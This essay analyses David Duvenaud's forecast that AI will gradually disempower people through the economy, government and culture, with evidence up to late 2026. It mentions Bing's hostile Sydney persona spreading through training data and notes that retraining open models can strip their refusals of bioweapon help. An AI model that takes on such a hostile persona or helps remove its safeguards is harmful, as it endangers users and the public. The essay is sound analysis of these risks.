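US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America (December 2026), so mass unemployment has not arrived in the country. But the figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it can't be used to test a forecast about machines that can do every job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. We would expect this if firms cut entry-level hiring before dismissing experienced staff. The gap alone doesn't prove that AI caused it, or that young people won't find good work elsewhere.

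Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times (December 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Of the three, this is the closest to the shift from wages to capital that Duvenaud expects, but the share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it doesn't show who owns the capital. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60% for over a century, but they used a different measure, so the two figures don't show a ten-point fall.

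Duvenaud's example that ordinary people can't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI is partly out of date. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and xAI has been part of SpaceX since February, so investors can no longer buy a stake in xAI alone. Fortune (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's public shareholders would have almost no control. A single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. A listing would therefore let ordinary people share in the profits but leave the decisions to others, which is the position Duvenaud considered vulnerable.

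The example does not show that AIs would gain at people's expense. A reader of Davidson's post pointed out in the discussion that rules that keep most people from investing restrict AIs at least as much. These rules favour wealthy human investors.

### *The Intelligence Curse* and Workshop Labs

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar diagnosis but propose building different technology. They predict "pyramid replacement", in which firms first hire fewer junior staff, then cut jobs level by level until some firms have no human employees. They expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow this down, and they deny that it is inevitable. Their plan is to protect the world against AI catastrophes, spread AI that makes people more productive, and strengthen democratic institutions.

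Workshop Labs, the company they are associated with, planned to put part of this into practice. Duvenaud advises the company and reviewed early drafts of the essays, so he is not an impartial judge. He said customers would upload their data to a secure store, and the company would train a personal assistant to work like a digital copy of them. Customers would pay the hosting costs and keep whatever the copy earned. He contrasted this with Mechanize, a company he described as trying to learn everyone's skills centrally, which would send more of the gains to capital.

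Wiblin asked why an employer would want a copy of him instead of the smartest AI available. Duvenaud agreed that the value of personal data would fall towards zero in the long term. Until then, people could profit from what they know about their own businesses and relationships. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) also discusses tacit knowledge, know-how that people have never written down, as a barrier to automation.

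Duvenaud worried that the company might help everyone automate themselves sooner, speeding up the process it wanted to slow. He compared it to Anthropic, which can present itself as more responsible than its rivals while creating many of the same long-term dangers. He said the founders were looking for a way to bind themselves to "only do the good thing", but it wasn't clear how they could do that.

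Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines is pursuing a related idea, AI that users can adapt. It said it wanted to build tools that work with people instead of automating everything, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, which it acknowledged was not the strongest available. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes Inkling as aimed at businesses that want a model they can customize. An employer that adapts such a model using its staff's knowledge may keep the gains that Workshop Labs wanted workers to have.

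## The forecast that people lose influence over government and culture

Once wages disappear, most people's income would depend on governments choosing to share what machines produce. Duvenaud expects governments to have less and less reason to do so. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people in the West have little direct control over their states even now. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argued that for the last two or three hundred years, Western states have treated their people well because they needed them, and because free people with secure property made a country grow faster.

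### Why states grant rights

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways a state depends on its citizens. Citizens pay taxes, so a government gains when they become more productive. They staff the police and the army, so a government that badly mistreats the public risks a mutiny, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. They also write and enforce the law, and an official's judgement often softens a harsh rule.

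Automation would weaken all of this. Tax revenue would come from AI profits, surveillance systems could detect unrest before it spread, and AI might draft laws too complex for people to follow without help. Elections could continue, and politicians would still make the formal decisions, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and carry them out. Duvenaud expects this to start well, with AI advisers helping politicians represent voters better than they do today.

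Duvenaud expects people to eventually give up all political control to AIs, but he doesn't see that as the main danger. He would worry less about an AI government that still needed people than about a human dictator who had no need of them.

Governments' need for their people has sometimes done little to protect them. Duvenaud said that even the worst regimes kill only a small fraction of their own population, and mentioned Cambodia as perhaps the worst case. The Khmer Rouge depended on farm labour, yet around a fifth of Cambodians died in less than four years.

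### Activism under a basic income

If a UBI is someone's only income, the main way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay their group more. Duvenaud therefore expects many citizens to become full-time activists, some of them reluctantly, and compares them to baby birds cheeping for food. Today, people can usually create wealth without making anyone else poorer. But people living on a UBI wouldn't affect how fast total wealth grew, so a bigger share for one group would mean a smaller share for another.

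Groups might then argue that other people's ways of life deserved less support, and the government would have to choose between them. Duvenaud thinks this would damage liberal tolerance, which he called precious and fragile. He acknowledged that everyone would gain if people joined together to win more support in total.

He doesn't think governments could live with so much activism. They can tolerate blockades and strikes now because most people have jobs and other responsibilities to return to. If "maybe 30% or 40%" of people had huge amounts of free time and could agitate as effectively as they can today, he said, the state would collapse. He gave no date and used the figure only as an illustration. Whichever party held power would have to restrict protest, and keeping people at home would no longer harm the economy.

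Duvenaud's examples came from Canada. He thinks the government ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than public health officials wanted because it needed people at work. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of the fire risk but let industrial activity continue. He also described the truckers who protested a vaccine rule by driving to the capital and honking for weeks. He said that in future, nobody will have a big truck. But a federal court later ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in using emergency powers against the truckers, and this check on the government didn't depend on anyone needing them.

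Retired people are a better test of the argument about free time, and their example counts against it. Many live mainly on state pensions and have plenty of time to defend them, which they do largely by voting. Rich democracies haven't responded by taking away their rights. The comparison is limited because pensioners live among workers who still have leverage and who expect pensions of their own.

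### Prussia, Norway and Saudi Arabia

Duvenaud supported the idea that states can stop investing in people with Allan Dafoe's account of why they started. Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how competition shapes states. In the 1700s, armies of musketeers were more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, and Prussia had to educate its people to form such armies. The elites didn't want a more powerful population, but military competition forced them to accept one. Duvenaud suggested that this process could reverse once armies no longer needed people.

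Prussia is an awkward example for an argument about rights. *Weak, Despotic or Inclusive?* (2023), which models the contest between state elites and society, uses early modern Prussia to illustrate a despotic state. It uses Switzerland, where elites and society started in balance and kept competing, to illustrate an inclusive one. Prussia expanded schooling in the eighteenth century but gave richer taxpayers more voting power until 1918. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that many rulers built public schools after internal violence because they wanted obedient subjects.

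A state's need for soldiers and workers can explain why it educates people, but it explains less well why they get a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. In both countries, people also organised and demanded change. If organised pressure is what wins rights, people could keep those rights after machines replace them as soldiers and workers, provided they can still organise. In that case, Duvenaud's forecast depends heavily on his claim that governments will suppress protest.

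He compared two modern oil states, Saudi Arabia and Norway. The Saudi government gets most of its wealth from oil and gives many relatives of the princes undemanding jobs. These relatives live well but have little political freedom, and they can lose their positions if they cause trouble. Norway had a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the oil wealth. Political scientists call countries that live on such income "rentier states", and Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments become less responsive when they don't need to tax their citizens.

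Norway gives some reason for hope. It was a democracy long before it found oil, so good institutions may survive a new source of wealth if they come first. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its people. Saudi Arabia raises a different problem for Duvenaud, because being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work without losing everything. The Saudi economy relies on millions of foreign workers who have very few rights, and employers can replace any one of them and have them deported.

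### Whether rivalry squeezes out welfare

Duvenaud's argument also relies on competition between countries. On 14 July 2025, he and three of his co-authors held a workshop on whether any good social arrangements could last after AGI. There, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Dafoe on how technological competition can pressure states to reduce protections for their citizens, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

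The argument has three steps, according to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). First, a society's institutions affect how well its people live. Second, they affect how well the society competes. Third, competition therefore selects some institutions over others over time, so a seemingly harmless technology can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that limit welfare. In a 2024 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote, MacInnes and co-authors wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

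Automation might put states that spend on their people at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Suppose a state spends 10 units on schools and health, and its people produce 15 more units as a result. A rival that cuts this spending ends up 5 units behind. If machines do all the work, the same spending adds no output, and the rival has 10 extra units for weapons.

| | Cost of welfare | Extra output from people | Effect on the state's resources |
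|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Machines do the work | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The loss matters only if the rivals are closely matched. A state with 1,000 units of resources that spends 10 on its people's welfare uses 1% of what it has. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same standard of living would take 0.01%. Competition would then put little pressure on welfare unless the rivals were almost evenly matched or people demanded a fixed share of the growing total.

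Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied to MacInnes at the workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones are copied, to argue that some stable outcomes preserve citizens' welfare, for example when only two states compete. Duvenaud was delighted that someone had stated a position clearly enough for another person to rebut it. Patell's result is relevant to a world dominated by the United States and China, but would be less reassuring if several other powers could still compete with them. Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI.

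In the interview, Wiblin doubted that rivalry would be fierce enough to end democracy. He didn't expect Britain to cancel elections just because its people had lost their jobs. He thought they would still want to defend their rights, and would at first have substantial wealth and be able to agitate. Duvenaud agreed that the change would be gradual, and said that leaders might see the danger and coordinate in time. He then gave the Prussian example as evidence that competition can override what a country's elites want.

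That only partly answers Wiblin, because the fact that competition once changed states doesn't show how strong it will be in future. Duvenaud's argument about activism is a better answer, because a government that fears constant unrest at home has a reason to restrict its citizens even if no foreign rival threatens it.

### Pressure on developers

Some of Duvenaud's nearer-term predictions can already be checked. He expected AI constitutions and system prompts to become one of the most important things people fight over in politics. A politician who wants to please a group could promise to add a line telling AI to put that group first, which is simpler than passing a complicated subsidy. He predicted that governments would pass such laws and that the result would at first be a "horrible kludge". He hoped people would eventually treat these documents as seriously as national constitutions,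 which are deliberately hard to change.

Wiblin asked about a modest rule that AI must obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Duvenaud replied that people would then fight over the laws, including those on which groups anyone could organise with or against.

Duvenaud cited the US order against "woke AI" as evidence that the fight had begun. President Trump signed it on 23 July 2025, about a month before the interview, so it helped shape the forecast and can't count as later evidence that the forecast was right. The order covers models that federal agencies buy and doesn't set the instructions for chatbots that other people use.

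The government's dispute with Anthropic is a better test. According to the Dispatches essay *AI and Its Discontents*, which is very critical of the AI industry and the administration, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain. They barred Anthropic and businesses that used its products from government contracts.

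This closely matches Duvenaud's prediction that governments would want AI that never refuses their orders. The two disputed uses are also central to his wider argument, because they would help a state watch its citizens and fight without soldiers who might disobey. He had expected labs to give in "one way or another", but Anthropic did not give in on these uses. However, one company's refusal does little to limit a government that can buy from its competitors. Dispatches reports that OpenAI and other companies quickly offered to do what Anthropic wouldn't, and that xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems.

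By mid-2026, the government and its suppliers relied on Claude so heavily that Dispatches expected the administration to concede while claiming victory. If so, this dependence would have given Anthropic some leverage, but it would protect ordinary citizens only while the company's limits matched their interests.

### Promises to protect jobs

Duvenaud expected every politician to promise to protect human jobs without having a workable way to slow automation. He expected voters to keep choosing candidates who promised human oversight, and to keep being disappointed. He added that governments rarely let people vote on issues the government considers important enough, and that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

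US policy has partly followed this pattern. In December 2025, after Congress declined to ban states from regulating AI, Trump tried to stop them by executive order. By March 2026, according to Dispatches, he had adopted a more populist tone and supported some measures on child safety and electricity prices. His plan still encouraged rapid construction of data centres and would have overridden state laws.

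Local opposition has had more direct effects. Residents in many parts of the United States have campaigned against data centres, and some councils have rejected proposed projects.

These rejections are partial evidence against Duvenaud. Residents influenced something the federal government considered important, against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies. But a council can restrict construction only in its own area, and opponents often object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise rather than to automation. A firm can still replace its staff with AI running in another state. Local opposition would slow automation only if so many places refused data centres that computing power became scarce or expensive.

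### How culture could stop serving people

Culture is the least developed part of the forecast, and Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as things that spread by being copied and compete for people to carry them. A good recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads because it helps those who adopt it. Other ideas spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, even harmful ideas have needed living human hosts, which has limited the damage they could do.

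Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said rejected violence and sex. A group with such beliefs will struggle to survive, although Catholic armies and inquisitors also did much to destroy the Cathars. He thinks selection against beliefs that harm the groups holding them is weaker now, because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture. It would weaken further if machines could create ideas and pass them to one another, because an idea could then spread without helping people, or even without people knowing about it.

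An early example in the paper is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the copying, but its spread shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

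Human culture could still flourish on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states around them. Duvenaud expects the pressure on human culture to be greatest while people still hold votes or vetoes that matter, because changing their minds would then be very valuable. This complicates Davidson's point that culture follows purchasing power, since people who still control spending would also be the most valuable to persuade.

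### GPT-4o and campaigns for AIs

Duvenaud gave the example of GPT-4o. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire the older model, but many users had formed intense relationships with GPT-4o and protested, so OpenAI brought it back. Nobody had planned for the model to attract defenders, but their attachment led OpenAI to spend more resources on running it.

Wiblin didn't see how this was disempowerment, and Duvenaud agreed that it wasn't, since people wanted GPT-4o and got it. He considered it an early sign because it showed that people will campaign to give resources to AIs. At present, human preferences largely determine which models survive. If people made fewer decisions, their preferences would have less effect on the next generation of models, which could leave people with even less influence.

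OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. Users' attachment to the model only delayed its removal, so the episode is weaker evidence of a lasting cultural force than it seemed in August 2025.

Duvenaud expects the campaigns to grow. People with few prospects may decide that siding with AIs is their best option, and some will become "civil rights warriors" for their AI companions. He said technology executives are already allied with AIs in a sense. Those who defend human interests may seem backward and "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of their own species. Wiblin noted that a chatbot that claims to be conscious and asks for freedom is bad for business, but a romantic companion is more appealing if it seems to have feelings.

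The dispute over how to treat AIs had begun before the interview. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In a 2025 essay on AI that seems conscious, he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous. He feared it would feed people's delusions, make them more dependent on AIs and divide society over AI rights. He and Duvenaud expect similar campaigns for AI rights, although Suleyman is surer that the campaigners would be wrong.

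Anthropic's feature is a small step compared with what Duvenaud expects, since it gives AIs no property, votes or claim on anyone's income. Even if people are harmed in the way Suleyman fears, concern for AIs may still be justified, and Duvenaud himself said that campaigners might be right.

### Models that people own

Duvenaud thinks people may get AI that is fully loyal to them only if they physically own it. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can write its system prompt and train it further, so neither a company nor a government can quietly change its instructions. Wiblin said the discussion had made him more enthusiastic about open models than ever.

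Countries might also compete to offer this freedom. Duvenaud imagined a future Ireland that attracted users by letting them write their own system prompts, as it now attracts companies with low taxes. He expected even that government to add a line forbidding the AI to conspire against Ireland.

Open models would help citizens organise, get honest advice and check what officials tell them. But they wouldn't restore the leverage that people lose when employers and armies stop needing them, and a government could still run far more copies on better hardware. Open models are therefore a partial remedy, most useful while people still have rights to defend.

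The same freedom makes open models dangerous. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but an owner who retrains it may be able to remove the refusal. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall every copy. At the 2025 workshop, the researcher Stephen Casper outlined ways to reduce the danger even when capable open models are widely available, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The more harm one person could do with an open model, the stronger the case would be for the government control that Duvenaud fears.
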